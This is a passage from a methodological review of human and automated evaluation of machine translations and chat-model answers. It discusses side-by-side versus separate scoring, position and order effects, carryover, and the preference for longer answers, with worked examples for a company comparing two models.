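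The larger effect was on each translator's consistency. Two systems often make the same mistake in the same words, and a fair judge should mark it in both translations. When translators marked an error in wording common to two Chinese–English translations, they marked it in both only 27 percent of the time in the pointwise format, compared with 68 percent side by side. Each omission creates a false difference between the systems. A major error counts for five points in this scoring method, while the average scores of good systems can be almost equal, as they were in the translation archive.

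The average gain in consistency is 38.5 percent in the abstract and 38.05 percent in the body of the paper. Both are percentage points, averaged over the two language pairs and several definitions of a match. In relative terms, consistency in Chinese–English more than doubled. Song and colleagues excluded one Chinese–English translator, who had marked far more errors than the others in the side-by-side format. That left 220 of the 377 segments, but the consistency figures are similar with this translator included.

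Consistency also rose for pairs of systems that the translators never saw together, from 27 to 47 percent in Chinese–English and from 46 to 64 percent in English–German. Song and colleagues suggest that making comparisons gave the translators a clearer idea of what counts as an error. But the pointwise data came from 2023 and the side-by-side data from 2024, so another year of practice could have made the translators more consistent about every pair. If practice accounts for the whole gain on pairs never shown together, showing translations side by side added about 21 points in Chinese–English and 16 in English–German, which is still a large effect.

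The display also changed which errors the translators found. In Chinese–English, major accuracy errors made up a larger share of the total when two translations were on the screen. The translators had earlier classed some of these as matters of terminology or style. But in 50 segments that Song and colleagues checked by hand, many were mistakes that the translators had missed in the pointwise format. A mistranslation in fluent English is easy to overlook without a different version to compare it with. Similarly, the company might notice a wrong tax threshold in A's answer only when it is shown next to B's.

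Song and colleagues estimate that plain ranking costs about a third less than pointwise error marking. It is cheaper because annotators don't have to mark errors, but it also gives less detail. Ranking produced the most ties, and it was the only format that reversed the order of any of the ten system pairs, although the reversed difference was not significant.

Side-by-side formats worked best on short texts. In Chinese–English, alpha for side-by-side error marking fell from 0.315 on the shortest third of segments to 0.171 on the longest third, below the 0.202 for pointwise marking. In English–German, alpha for plain ranking fell from 0.314 to 0.165, below the 0.231 for pointwise marking on the longest segments. Song and colleagues suspect that long passages overload the person comparing them. The longest English–German group averaged 129 words per segment, and many chat answers are longer,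 so the gains in agreement may not carry over to them.

### Up to four translations on a screen

In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) varied the number of translations on the screen but kept the rating task the same. Professional translators saw one, two, three or four translations at a time, marked the errors and scored each translation from 0 to 100. Each of the 38 documents had ten English–Japanese translations, one of them by a human. Each translator judged all versions of a given document with the same number on the screen, and that number varied between documents.

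| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Average disagreement between translators | Average score | Gap between best and worst system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 points | 72.9 | 22.4 points |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 points | 79.7 | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 points | 76.9 | 18.7 points |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 points | 76.8 | 16.5 points |

Showing three translations at once cut annotation time by 31 percent and disagreement by 15 percent, and Zouhar and colleagues recommend this format. Part of the time saving came from annotators marking fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, so the time per marked error fell by only 13 percent. The lower error count doesn't fit well with the idea that comparison reveals errors.

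The lower disagreement is also less of an improvement than it appears, because the gap between the best and worst systems shrank by 17 percent, and raters who disagree less about smaller differences don't necessarily rank the systems more reliably. When Zouhar and colleagues ranked the systems using only part of the data, the average correlation with the full ranking (Kendall's tau) was 0.802 when raters saw one translation at a time and 0.813 when they saw three. So the main benefit for system rankings was speed. In a separate small study with one translation on the screen, clearer instructions and a scale with described levels lowered disagreement from 15.9 to 13.4 points, which is proportionally about as much as changing the display did.

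Scores rose by four to seven points on average when translations appeared together, so one model's score from a side-by-side study isn't comparable with another model's score from a pointwise study. The human translation moved from fifth place when shown alone to third when three or four versions were shown together, though chance could explain the change.

### Scores and choices for the same chat answers

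The most direct comparison of the two formats for chat answers is *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), which used a small model that is now obsolete. The study collected human scores from 1 to 7 for single answers, and separately had people choose between two answers to the same prompt or call them equal. The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6 percent of 500 pairs. Bansal and colleagues call the rest inconsistent, but in most of them one format produced a tie and the other a preference. The formats favoured opposite answers in 14.2 percent of all pairs.

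People don't always repeat their own choices, so perfect agreement between the two methods is the wrong standard. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers side by side again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons, or 74 percent where the first preference had been strong and 59 percent where it had been slight. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the answer preferred by the side-by-side raters scored higher than the other answer 40 percent of the time when the two were scored separately, tied with it 40 percent of the time and scored lower 21 percent of the time. That 40 percent agreement is well below 68 percent, but the two studies used different people and material, and whole-number scores produce many ties.

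Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the format affects which model wins. They trained one automatic scorer on a language model's ratings and another on its choices, and used each scorer to pick the best of 64 answers from the small model. Human judges then compared the picks with answers from a reference model on 553 new prompts. When the judges made side-by-side choices, the scorer trained on choices raised the small model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the scorer trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When they rated answers separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. A difference between two win rates on 553 prompts has a standard error of up to about three points, so the apparent reversal could be chance. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a format favours models tuned with the same format.

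Outside chat, scores and choices tend to put items in a similar order, and choices are somewhat more consistent between raters. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.85 between experts' direct scores and Bradley-Terry strengths from human comparisons of the same items. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts both rated and compared Chinese paintings, with five experts judging 50 paintings in each of three categories. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.697 for ratings and 0.795 for comparisons.

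Each expert rated each painting once on each quality but compared it with others about 24 times, so the comparisons had the advantage of more data. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons were still more consistent than ratings after they equalised the number of judgments. They nevertheless used ratings to set the scale, because comparisons rank the paintings but don't show whether even the best one is good.

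### Exaggerated differences and absolute quality

A more basic objection from psychologists is that people who see two options side by side may care about differences they wouldn't otherwise notice. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems. Some considered several sales figures together and predicted how happy each would make them, on a scale from 1 to 9. Others considered only one figure.

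| Copies sold | Happiness, figures seen together | Happiness, one figure seen |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Ratings for selling 80 and 240 copies differed by 5.20 points among students who saw the figures together and by 0.72 among those who saw only one. Hsee and Zhang argue that seeing options together exaggerates differences of degree but usually not differences of kind, such as selling some copies or none. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021) and found the same pattern, though FORRT's catalogue of replications lists their overall result as mixed in its entry *Distinction Bias*.

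The company's users will normally see one answer. If A's birthday greetings are slightly warmer than B's, raters who see both may regularly choose A, while users who receive only B's greeting are just as happy. The objection is weaker for correctness than for style. A factual error is closer to a difference in kind, because it harms even a user who has no other answer to compare it with.

Song and colleagues reply that side-by-side error marking left the systems' absolute scores stable. All ten system pairs had the same order as in the pointwise format. Calculated from the published averages, the mean gap between paired systems was 0.14 standard deviations in both formats. But Song and colleagues had divided each translator's scores by their standard deviation, which would hide an exaggeration that stretched all scores equally.

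They also point to GPT-4, which appeared in two English–German pairs and scored −0.29 in one and −0.31 in the other (lower is better). This is a weak test of contrast because the systems it was paired with were almost equally good, at −0.35 and −0.32. A stronger test would put GPT-4's translation next to an excellent one in one pair and a terrible one in the other.

The unstandardised scores from Zouhar and colleagues are better evidence against the objection that comparison exaggerates differences. The gap between the best and worst systems shrank when translators saw several versions together. With three translations on the screen, the worst system gained 6.5 points and the best gained 2.8. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options*, an article on consumer research, describes a partly similar pattern, in which seeing products together makes poor ones look better and good ones look worse.

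Zouhar and colleagues found a small contrast effect. A translation scored about 0.5 points out of 100 lower when a stronger one was on the same screen, and the direction of the effect was the same for every display size and both measures of the competition's strength. This result fits Thurstone's guess that contrast would be slight for complex material. With ten systems in random combinations, the effect largely averages out. In a study with only two models, the weaker one always appears next to the stronger one, so the effect would widen the gap between them, but only by about half a point.

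These findings concern separate scores. Choices are harder to defend against the objection because a choice doesn't record how much better the preferred answer is. In Song and colleagues' Chinese–English data, the systems HW-TSC and ONLINE-A differed by at most 0.03 standard deviations in the two error-marking formats, which was not significant, but HW-TSC was clearly ahead in plain ranking. One pair of English–German systems differed significantly in both error-marking formats but not in ranking.

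A high win rate need not mean a large difference between two answers. By Thurstone's law, the better answer also wins more often when raters' impressions vary less, which may happen when both answers are on the screen. This helps a company that only wants to know which model is better, but it makes the win rate a misleading measure of how much users would gain. Two answers with the same serious mistake can also split the votes evenly without anyone recording the mistake. Scoring each answer separately with both on the screen avoids these problems and still lets raters compare them.

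### Carryover when answers appear one at a time

Raters who see one answer at a time can still compare it with earlier ones. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for such carryover in existing data from online workers. They predicted each judgment from the worker's previous judgment and a measure of the correct answer:

$$Y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1Y_{t-1}+\beta_2G_t+\text{error}$$

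Here $Y_t$ and $Y_{t-1}$ are the worker's scores for the current and previous items, and $G_t$ is an expert's score or the average of many workers' scores for the current item. If workers judge every item independently, $\beta_1$ should be zero. A negative value means scores move away from the previous score, as in a contrast effect, and a positive value means they move towards it.

The direction of the carryover depended on the task. When reliable workers judged which of two events happened first, $\beta_1$ was −0.57 on the log-odds scale, so giving one label cut the odds of giving it again by about 43 percent. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, $\beta_1$ was −0.17, a reduction of 16 percent. Workers might have expected the two labels to alternate, a form of the gambler's fallacy. Ratings of emotion in news headlines showed no significant carryover among reliable workers.

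In translation ratings, the effect was positive but small. A previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next score by 0.03 standard deviations among reliable workers, and by 0.19 among workers who had failed quality checks. Among reliable workers, the effect fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item session to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they had settled on a scale. Some of the effect may not be carryover, since a worker who slowly becomes stricter also gives neighbouring items similar scores.

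Mathur and colleagues also found that translations scored higher after a high-scoring item than after a low-scoring one. The gap was 0.18 standard deviations when they used one worker's score for each translation and 0.12 when they averaged 15. Averaging didn't remove it because all the workers had seen the items in the same order. The comparison apparently doesn't adjust for translation quality, and the coefficient of 0.03 implies a gap of only about 0.07. They recommend a separate random order for each worker. A Williams square would also balance how often each model follows each of the others.

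A carryover of 0.03 would hardly affect the company's comparison. If A's answers scored half a standard deviation above average and B's always came next, B's scores would rise by 0.015 standard deviations.

Carryover can be much larger when raters have no fixed scale. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, Wang and Pananjady (2022) showed online workers ten circles one by one and asked them to rank each by size among all ten, from 1 for the smallest to 10 for the largest. Workers could not change earlier answers. One group of 25 saw the five smallest circles and then the five largest. Another 25 saw the five largest twice, in different orders. The last five circles were the same in both groups, but their average score was 8.99 in the first group and 6.78 in the second.

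The instructions account for most of that gap. The five largest circles have an average rank of 8 among ten different circles, but 5.5 when the other five are copies of them, so perfect answers would have differed by 2.5 points. The second group provides clearer evidence of bias. Its workers gave the same five circles an average of 7.94 the first time and 6.78 the second time, as they learned that none were small.

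A further experiment shows that such shifts can reverse a comparison. Fifty workers saw five circles, starting with the smallest, followed by three large ones and then the second smallest. At the end, 25 workers correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had given the two circles scores that did not match that order. Another group of 50 saw the second smallest circle first and the smallest last, and 47 of them both remembered the order correctly and gave scores that matched it. Wang and Pananjady attribute the errors to workers changing their scale as they saw more circles. Raters of chat answers could avoid some of these errors if they saw examples of each score beforehand or were allowed to revise earlier scores, as the translators in Zouhar and colleagues' study were.

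*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) offers only anecdotal evidence, from experienced annotators who rated how subjective 1,000 texts were on a scale from 0 to 100. In an interview, one annotator recalled that after several subjective texts in a row, the next ones seemed more objective. Gailit and colleagues did not measure the size of this effect. Two of the annotators rated 250 of the texts again four months later, and their old and new scores correlated at only 0.58 and 0.42. However, 220 of those texts were ones on which the annotators had originally disagreed strongly, so the low correlations don't represent ordinary texts.

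Ratings can also drift over a session regardless of the previous item. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed labels that 908 people gave to tweets in batches of 50. By the end of a batch, people were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call a tweet hateful and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive than at the start. Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom as a cause. Balancing the order cancels this drift if it affects all models equally.

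None of these experiments measured carryover between two models' answers to the same prompt, which is what matters when the same rater scores both answers. A rater who has just read model A's explanation of inheritance tax can compare model B's with it much more closely than a worker can compare unrelated sentences. The effect could therefore be larger than 0.03, and it could push the second rating away from the first instead of toward it.

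## Experiments on the position of an answer

The earlier calculations assumed that the first of two equally good answers wins either 86 percent or 52.5 percent of the time. How much the company gains from exact counterbalancing depends on which figure is closer to the actual rate among its own raters. Experimenters can measure the position effect in people only if they know where each answer appeared and did not put the better answers in one position more often than the other.

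### Crowd workers and experts judging the same answers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had people compare answers with deliberate flaws. GPT-4 wrote 12 types of answer to each of 40 general questions. Some were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and others had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. Wu and Aji checked all the answers by hand and edited those that lacked the intended flaw.

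Twelve types form 132 ordered pairs, so showing every pair in both orders for all 40 questions took 5,280 comparisons. The 377 crowd workers made about 14 comparisons each. They could declare a tie, and they had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. Twenty experts judged a sample of 200 comparisons from the same set, ten each. All the experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country.

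The crowd workers' comparisons were exactly counterbalanced, so only position or chance could produce extra votes for the first answer. But no worker made more than 20 comparisons, so different people usually judged the two orders of a pair. The study therefore measures the average position effect across workers, not the consistency of individual workers.

The paper's introduction calls the crowd workers "(almost) unbiased" about order, while its analysis reports a "distinct and notable preference" for the first answer. Neither passage gives a percentage. Both descriptions could be fair if the preference was real but small. For example, with 5,280 comparisons and no ties, a split of 52% to 48% would be 2.9 standard errors from even, which is unlikely to be chance but makes little practical difference. Ties and differences between workers would reduce this precision somewhat.

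The experts tended to choose the second answer and called more ties. However, 200 comparisons are enough to reliably detect only a split of about 60 to 40, and fewer than 200 produced a winner. The better answer may also have been placed second more often than first by chance. The fact that the two groups favoured opposite positions is therefore weak evidence that expertise changes the direction of the effect.

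The small effect of position among the crowd workers is more striking because they were poor at judging quality. Wu and Aji converted the votes to Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The crowd's ratings ran from 921 for the worst type of answer to 1091 for the best, which implies that the best would beat the worst about 73 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent among the experts (counting a tie as half a win). If workers who could barely tell the answers apart had usually defaulted to the same side, they would have shown a large preference for it. Their votes look more like random inconsistency, although some workers may have favoured the left and others the right.

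### Repeating comparisons with the sides swapped

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) included a swap test in a study of 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers used a smartphone app to compare two answers to the same question. They could call a tie, and they explained each choice aloud. Three people judged each comparison, and the majority decided it. Each model's answers appeared first as often as second. For the swap test, the study added duplicates of a random 10 percent of the comparisons, nearly 2,000 in all, with the answers in reverse order.

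On average, over 90 percent of the verdicts stayed the same after the swap, which limits how large the average position effect can be. If exactly 90 percent stayed the same and the first answer won both times in the other 10 percent, the first answer would win half of the comparisons in the consistent pairs and all of those in the rest, or 55 percent overall. The true effect was probably smaller, because people would have changed some verdicts even without a swap. Watts and colleagues also found no particular preference for either option across the whole study.

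The company shouldn't expect such consistency from single raters, who are less consistent than a majority of three. If three people each independently pick the better answer with a probability of 0.86, their majority verdict will be the same twice about 90 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for one person. In the three-day repeat test described earlier, individuals repeated 68 percent of their choices.

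Many of the comparisons were also easy. The models ranged from GPT-4o to small open models not tuned for Indian languages, and when one answer is clearly better, swapping the order usually doesn't change the verdict. Comparing two versions of the company's own model would probably produce more close pairs and more changed verdicts.

### When better answers may fill one position

The 52.5 percent figure comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset for training reward models, which score answers automatically. Three to five annotators scored two answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not call a tie. The overall verdict was the rounded average of the three most similar judgments,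 so when annotators disagreed it could still round to zero, meaning a tie.

The second answer won 41.6 percent of the tasks and the first won 36.5 percent, a gap of 5.1 points. If the remaining tasks count as half a win for each answer, the second answer's win rate is 52.5 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may have been more impressed by the answer they read last, or that stronger models may have supplied the second answer more often. If the stronger of two models wins 70 percent of the time, putting it second in only 56 percent of the pairs would produce the entire gap.

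The second answer received the higher helpfulness score in 39.3 percent of tasks and the first in 33.9 percent, a gap of about the same size. This could reflect a real difference in quality, but the annotators had both answers in front of them when they scored, so reading order could also have affected the scores.

The second answer received 56 percent of the slight preferences but only 52 percent of the stronger ones. If the whole gap had arisen because stronger models were placed second more often, the second answer should have received at least 56 percent of the stronger preferences too. A position effect fits this pattern better, because position has more influence when the answers are close in quality. The evidence is only suggestive, since the placement of the models could have differed between close and one-sided pairs.

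*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later dataset of 40,476 comparisons of answers from 17 models, has the same problem on a larger scale. Its verdicts run from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The last column below gives each average's distance from zero in standard errors, treating the comparisons as independent.

| Type of prompt | Comparisons | Average verdict | Standard errors from zero |
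|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.030 | 2.0 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 0.023 | 0.8 |
| Programming | 8,857 | −0.128 | 6.3 |
| Languages other than English | 8,063 | 0.042 | 2.2 |
| All | 40,476 | −0.003 | 0.3 |

The overall average is almost zero because raters' preference for the first answer in programming offsets weaker preferences for the second elsewhere. The programming result is too large to be chance, though it is only 0.07 standard deviations of the verdicts. Programming answers were the longest on average, and answers in other languages, where raters most favoured the second position, were the shortest. Perhaps raters of long answers tire before they finish the second one, but four types of prompt are too few to test that idea. Wang and colleagues again acknowledge that uneven placement of the models could explain the averages.

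A small sample can be unbalanced in answer position even when the full dataset is balanced. In *PERSO* (2026), Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues tested whether language models can tell which of two online replies changed someone's mind. The successful reply came first in half of the 200 pairs. Three people judged a random sample of 20 pairs, and the successful reply came second in most of them.

Suppose the correct reply came second in 14 of the 20, and a person with no position bias chose correctly 75 percent of the time. That person would choose the second reply 12 times on average and would seem to favour that position. Zamani and colleagues therefore caution against treating the human choices as evidence of position bias. About a quarter of random samples of 20 from this dataset would have the correct reply in the same position at least 13 times, so experimenters should balance the subset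 that people judge as well as the full set.

In a more extreme example, the interface in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) always showed the correct answer first on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. People chose the first option 38.2 percent of the time there and 20.9 percent of the time on other tests, where the order was random. The paper interprets the higher figure as a sign of position bias. But because the first option was always correct on GPQA Diamond, 38.2 percent is also people's accuracy, and it may show only that they did better than guessing. On the tests with random order, they chose the first option less often than the 25 percent expected by chance.

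### Why the results differ

The human rating studies suggest much smaller average effects of position than the 86 percent share on the code-completion platform does. One likely reason is that their raters had to pay attention to both answers. Wu and Aji imposed a delay, Watts and colleagues asked for a spoken explanation, and the HelpSteer2 annotators scored each answer before choosing. A programmer, by contrast, can accept the top suggestion without considering the others. None of the studies compared raters with and without these requirements, so this explanation is untested.

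The size of the screen seems to matter less. Answers in the Indian-language study could be up to 300 words long, so two would often not have fit on a smartphone screen, yet changing their order rarely changed the verdict. Instructions may also play a part. In a later round of Wu and Aji's study, the interface included an instruction not to let the order affect judgment. This might weaken a preference for the first answer or lead some careful raters to overcorrect.

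As in the earlier Bradley-Terry example, order changes win rates less when one answer is much better than the other. A study with many one-sided comparisons can therefore find little position bias even if the same raters would show more of it on close pairs.

A tie option may also reduce the effect, because raters who see no difference don't have to choose an answer. The HelpSteer2 study left out ties to make annotators look harder for small differences. That may have produced more information about quality, but it could also have led some annotators who saw no difference to vote for the second answer. The tie option can't explain the direction of the effect, since Wu and Aji's crowd workers and experts both had one but favored opposite positions.

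Position can also matter more for one kind of text than another. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read an AI summary of product reviews either before or after the reviews. The summary had more influence on their attitudes and intention to buy when it came first, whereas the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants did not choose between the two texts, so the experiment doesn't measure a position effect in side-by-side rating. It does make it more plausible that one model's answers could benefit more than another's from being read first, as in the earlier hypothetical case.

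None of the studies of side-by-side rating reports both how often raters repeat a verdict when the order stays the same and how often they do when it changes. Without both figures, it remains uncertain how much position bias individual raters have. This uncertainty matters less for the company's average results, because counterbalancing removes almost all of an average effect as small as the ones in these studies.

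### Automated judges

Language models acting as judges can have much stronger position effects. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, gave four models 1,200 pairs of news summaries of similar length, each in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the summaries reversed 24 to 53 percent of their verdicts. They usually favoured the position next to the source article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first for 52 percent of the pairs and whichever came second for 1 percent. When the article came last, the model chose whichever summary came second for 26 percent and whichever came first for 7 percent. Allowing a verdict of "equal" reduced outright reversals in seven of eight settings but increased total disagreement between the orders in six, because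 judges often called a tie in only one order.

Other automated judges are steadier. GPT-4 was over 90 percent consistent in the Indian-language study, and *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that swapping the order reversed fewer than 9 percent of one judge's verdicts in each of two studies. That judge favoured the second statement in one study and had almost no average preference in the other. Repeating identical requests changed only 1.4 percent of its verdicts, so most of the reversals came from the order. Repeat tests matter for automated judges too. In Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, and an average of 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's most common one. *FiRE* (2026), a study of translation evaluation, found that sensitivity to order was partly separate from the difficulty of the comparison.

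These reversal rates are not estimates for people. A model that always gives the same response to the same prompt can reverse its verdict only if the order affects it. A 50 percent reversal rate would therefore indicate a severe position effect in such a model, but people can produce the same rate through inconsistency alone. The causes may also differ. A rater can look back and forth between two answers, whereas a model processes the prompt as one sequence of text, and changing the layout was enough to move the favoured position in the study by Zarei and colleagues. That study used no human raters, and its summaries were unusually similar in length and content. The company can get a more relevant estimate by counting how often the first answer wins in its own counterbalanced ratings.

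## Why these designs do not remove the preference for longer answers

If raters tend to choose longer answers and A's answers are usually longer, A has an advantage under every design described so far. The company can balance position by putting A's answer on the left in half of the ratings, but it can't balance length this way, because length is part of what each model produces.

Suppose the models are equally good in all other respects and the longer answer wins a share $w$ of comparisons. If A's answer is the longer one in a share $q$ of the pairs, A's expected share of the wins is

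$$0.5+(2q-1)(w-0.5)$$

In one recent dataset of human judgments, people chose the longer answer 60.2 percent of the time. If $w$ is 60.2 percent and A's answer is longer in 80 percent of the pairs, A wins 56.1 percent of comparisons even if its answers are no better. With 400 independent ratings, that is 2.4 standard errors from an even split, so the company would probably announce a winner. Collecting 10,000 ratings would narrow the 95 percent confidence interval to about 55.1 to 57.1 percent, but would not remove the bias.

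In the earlier equation for a rating, the average benefit A gets from its length is part of $\mu_A$. Any extra benefit on prompts where A writes at unusual length is part of the model-by-prompt interaction, and a rater's particular liking for long answers is part of the model-by-rater interaction. All three terms remain after subtraction. Pairing and blocking lower the standard error without changing the estimate, so they make a lead that comes from length look more convincing.

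### Experiments that change the length

To find out whether asking for longer answers makes people prefer them, experimenters have to vary the length themselves. In their study of flawed answers, Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write each type of answer in about 100 words and again in about 50. The table gives the Elo ratings from the two groups of people.

| Type of answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
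|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Both groups rated the longer version higher for every type of answer. For correct answers, the rating gap implies the longer version would win 67 percent of the time among crowd workers and 68 percent among experts. The crowd workers also rated long answers with several major errors 55 points above short correct ones. The experts did not, but they rated long answers with one minor error above short correct ones.

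Averaged over the six types, the longer version gained 154 Elo points among experts and 93 among crowd workers. These ratings don't support Wu and Aji's judgment, based on a breakdown of choices by length, that experts were the group least biased toward long answers. But each type appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so the difference between the groups could be chance.

A correct answer of 100 words normally contains more information than a correct answer of 50 words. Wu and Aji note that their scoring criteria included the level of detail, so raters who preferred the more detailed answer were partly following instructions. The experiment shows what happens when a model writes more, but it doesn't isolate the effect of saying the same thing in more words.

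Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, came closer to separating the two. They had GPT-4 write a usual, a concise and a detailed answer to each prompt in a standard set. When people compared the new answers with the usual ones, the concise answers won 10.8 percent of the time and the detailed answers 61.6 percent. In a further test, they pasted three copies of the usual answer together, which tripled the length and added no information. These answers won less than half of their comparisons with the originals, and long answers full of loosely related material did much worse. GPT-4 was the judge in this test, so people might react differently, but they seem unlikely to like the repetition either.

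### Length in ordinary answers

Most findings about length come from answers that models wrote without any instruction about how long to be. The 60.2 percent figure comes from *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which presents a dataset of 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Each pair had one annotator, who compared the answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and someone else reviewed the judgments.

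The 60.2 percent is an average over the five criteria and the seven languages, with a tie counting as half a choice for each answer. Annotators called a tie in 95 percent of the safety judgments, which pulls the average toward 50 percent. For overall quality, they chose the longer answer 67.8 percent of the time. At that rate, A would win 60.7 percent of the company's comparisons. The rate for overall quality ranged from 58 percent in Norwegian and Spanish to 87 percent in Hindi.

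Part of this variation may come from the models. In Hindi, GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 298 words and the Mistral model's averaged 120. If GPT-4o-mini also writes better Hindi, longer answers would often win even if raters didn't care about length. Mikhailov and colleagues note that length and content vary together in their data, so the 60.2 percent in the company's example is an assumed effect of length, not a measured one.

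Very long answers seem to lose the advantage of length. In the study of Indian languages by Watts and colleagues, the longer answer won more often as the gap in length grew to about 100 words, then less often as the gap grew further. Watts and colleagues suspect that some of the longest answers were gibberish, because many of the models were weak in these languages. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *HUMAN FEEDBACK IS NOT GOLD STANDARD*, found a similar pattern in English. Crowd workers scored 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, and a separate group marked the errors. Scores rose with length until the texts became repetitive. A linear adjustment for length would fit either pattern badly.

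Replacing human raters with automated judges does not remove the preference for longer answers. The twelve judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested chose the longer answer in 64.9 percent of comparisons on average, and ten of them chose it more often than people did. For overall quality, judges and people differed by 0.2 percentage points in how often they chose the longer answer when the two answers were within 25 percent of each other in length. When one answer was at least twice as long, judges chose it 9.1 points more often than people did. Watts and colleagues, however, found people slightly more inclined than GPT-4 to choose the longer answer, so whether judges or people prefer length more depends on the judge and the material.

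Like length, how confident an answer sounds can still affect ratings after pairing and blocking. Hosking and colleagues also told models to sound either authoritative or unsure of the topic. Crowd workers marked factual errors in 2.2 percent of the authoritative answers, while Hosking and colleagues found them in 24.6 percent of the ones they checked. For the hesitant answers, the figures were 7.1 and 12.5 percent. If A sounds surer than B, more of A's mistakes will go unnoticed, whichever side of the screen A appears on.

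### Setting the length in advance

The simplest remedy is to limit the length of answers when the models write them. Watts and colleagues set a maximum of 300 words, but under that limit one model can still write 280 words and the other 100. The longer answers in their study still tended to win.

A target length works better than a maximum. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many prompts leave the expected length unclear and recommends stating it. If the company asks both models for about 150 words and shows raters the same instruction, a 400-word answer counts as a failure to follow the prompt rather than a display of thoroughness.

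However, with a 150-word target, the company is comparing how well the models write short answers. A model that normally explains inheritance tax in 400 words may do it badly in 150, while a terse model loses nothing. Users will still get answers at each model's usual length unless the company also sets a limit in its product.

### Comparing answers of similar length

If the company wants to keep the models' usual answers, it can account for length when it chooses or analyses the pairs. Hu and colleagues proposed a version of this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares each model's answers to 805 prompts with answers from a fixed reference model. They had GPT-4 write five reference answers to every prompt, one for each 200-word range from 0 to 1,000 words. They then compared each tested answer with the reference answer in the same range.

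Against these matched references, the human-judged win rate of GPT-4's concise answers rose from 10.8 to 29.6 percent, while the rate for its detailed answers fell from 61.6 to 56.0 percent. Some of the remaining gap may come from length, because the ranges are wide enough that answers of 40 and 190 words fall in the same one. The rest of the gap suggests that telling a model to be brief or thorough changes more than the word count.

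The company has only one answer from each model to each prompt, so it would have to divide its existing pairs into groups, or *strata*. It could calculate A's win rate separately for pairs where A's answer is longer and pairs where B's is longer, then average the two with equal weight. In the example, these rates are 60.2 and 39.8 percent, and the average is the correct 50 percent. This is the same correction as averaging A's win rates in first and second place, but here the company can't choose how often A's answer is longer. With a split of 80 to 20, the average depends heavily on the small group, so the company needs about 56 percent more ratings than with an even split to get the same precision.

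Stratifying by which answer is longer also treats a 10-word gap the same as a 300-word gap. If A's longer answers are much longer than B's and its shorter answers are only slightly shorter, A keeps some of its advantage from length. The company could use narrower strata or keep only pairs within, say, 10 percent of each other in length, but it would then discard more ratings.

The prompts in each group may also differ. Two models probably write similar amounts when the prompt asks for a fact or a two-line greeting, and different amounts when it asks for advice. A comparison restricted to matched pairs would then mostly cover simple requests. If B writes more than A only on the tax questions B knows well, B's wins on those prompts reflect knowledge as well as length.

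### A length term in the analysis

Regression uses all the pairs. The analyst adds a length term to the Bradley-Terry model in the same way as an order term:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A beats B})}{P(\text{B beats A})}=\theta_A-\theta_B+\lambda z$$

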